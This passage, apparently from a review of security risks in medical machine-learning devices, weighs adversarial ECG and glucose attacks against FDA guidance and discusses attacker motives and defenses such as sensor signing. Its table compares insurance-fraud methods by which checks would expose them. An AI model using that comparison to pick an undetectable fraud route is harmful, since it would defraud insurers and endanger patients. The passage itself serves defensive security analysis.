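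The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none took place. An insulin overdose caused by a falsified reading looks much like one caused by a failed sensor, and clinicians have little reason to look for an attacker. Abtahi also estimates that a hospital would often need months to notice a poisoned model. However, in the literature that the device review covers, researchers have found no case that only an adversarial perturbation could explain, and such attacks require far more preparation than the ransomware that criminals already use profitably.

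The FDA tells manufacturers that they cannot estimate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data, the way engineers do for mechanical failures. They should instead assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, and expect this to become easier over the years that a device stays in use. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss adversarial examples on the grounds that nobody has used one against a patient. It can still argue that an attacker would find one hard to build and deliver, and the weak results on real ECG hardware would support that argument.

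### Who would have a reason to attack

The best-known argument for taking the threat seriously is financial. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, point to fraud in billing and clinical trials. Health-care providers earn more for some diagnoses than for others, and insurers increasingly use software to check claims. A provider could alter a recording so that the software approves a treatment the patient does not need. A company testing a drug would have a similar motive if an algorithm measured the trial's results. In both cases, the person who supplies the data benefits from a wrong answer and does not need to break into a computer system.

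Skeptics argue that anyone able to alter the signal has simpler ways to cheat or do harm. For fraud, this depends on how the insurer checks claims. The table shows which checks would expose each method a clinic could use to get paid for treating atrial fibrillation in a patient whose heart rhythm is normal.

| Method | Software that reads the ECG | Comparison with the patient's older ECGs | Cardiologist who reads the ECG |
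|---|---|---|---|
| False diagnosis code with the real ECG | Exposes it | Does not | Exposes it |
| Another patient's ECG | Does not | Exposes it | Does not |
| Adversarial example | Does not | Does not | Sees a normal rhythm, but may blame the software |

If nobody looks at the recording, a false code is enough without an adversarial example. If software reads the ECG but nobody compares it with older ones, another patient's recording works better, since it would also convince a cardiologist. The adversarial example is the best choice only against an insurer that uses software both to read the ECG and to compare it with older ones, and seldom asks a cardiologist. In that case, a clinic whose fraud is discovered can also claim that the software made an honest mistake. The clinic would still need to know the insurer's model or have a surrogate model whose adversarial examples also fool the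 insurer's.

The skeptics have the stronger case when the attacker wants to injure a patient. Bird and colleagues caused a wrong insulin dose with false glucose readings, without exploiting any weakness in a learned model. Criminals who want a ransom have even less use for a hidden perturbation, because a hospital has to notice an attack before it will pay to end it.

This could change as crude attacks become harder. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that an attacker has to keep false values physiologically plausible for the system to accept them. Every plausibility check or anomaly detector that a manufacturer adds gives attackers more reason to make subtle changes instead of obvious ones. If the sensor signs its data, an app that verifies the signature rejects both kinds of change. Signing is therefore a better first defense than a more robust model against an outside attacker on the radio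 link.

Signing protects much less against insiders, who have the clearest motives in the published scenarios. A technician who connects the electrodes, or a cardiologist who controls the recording before it is signed, can supply false data through the normal channel. The fraud that Finlayson and colleagues describe also falls largely outside the rules for medical devices. US law does not treat software that only processes insurance claims as a device, so neither section 524B nor the FDA's guidance requires insurers to test their claims software against altered ECGs. Insurers do have a financial reason to run such tests, because they would bear the loss.
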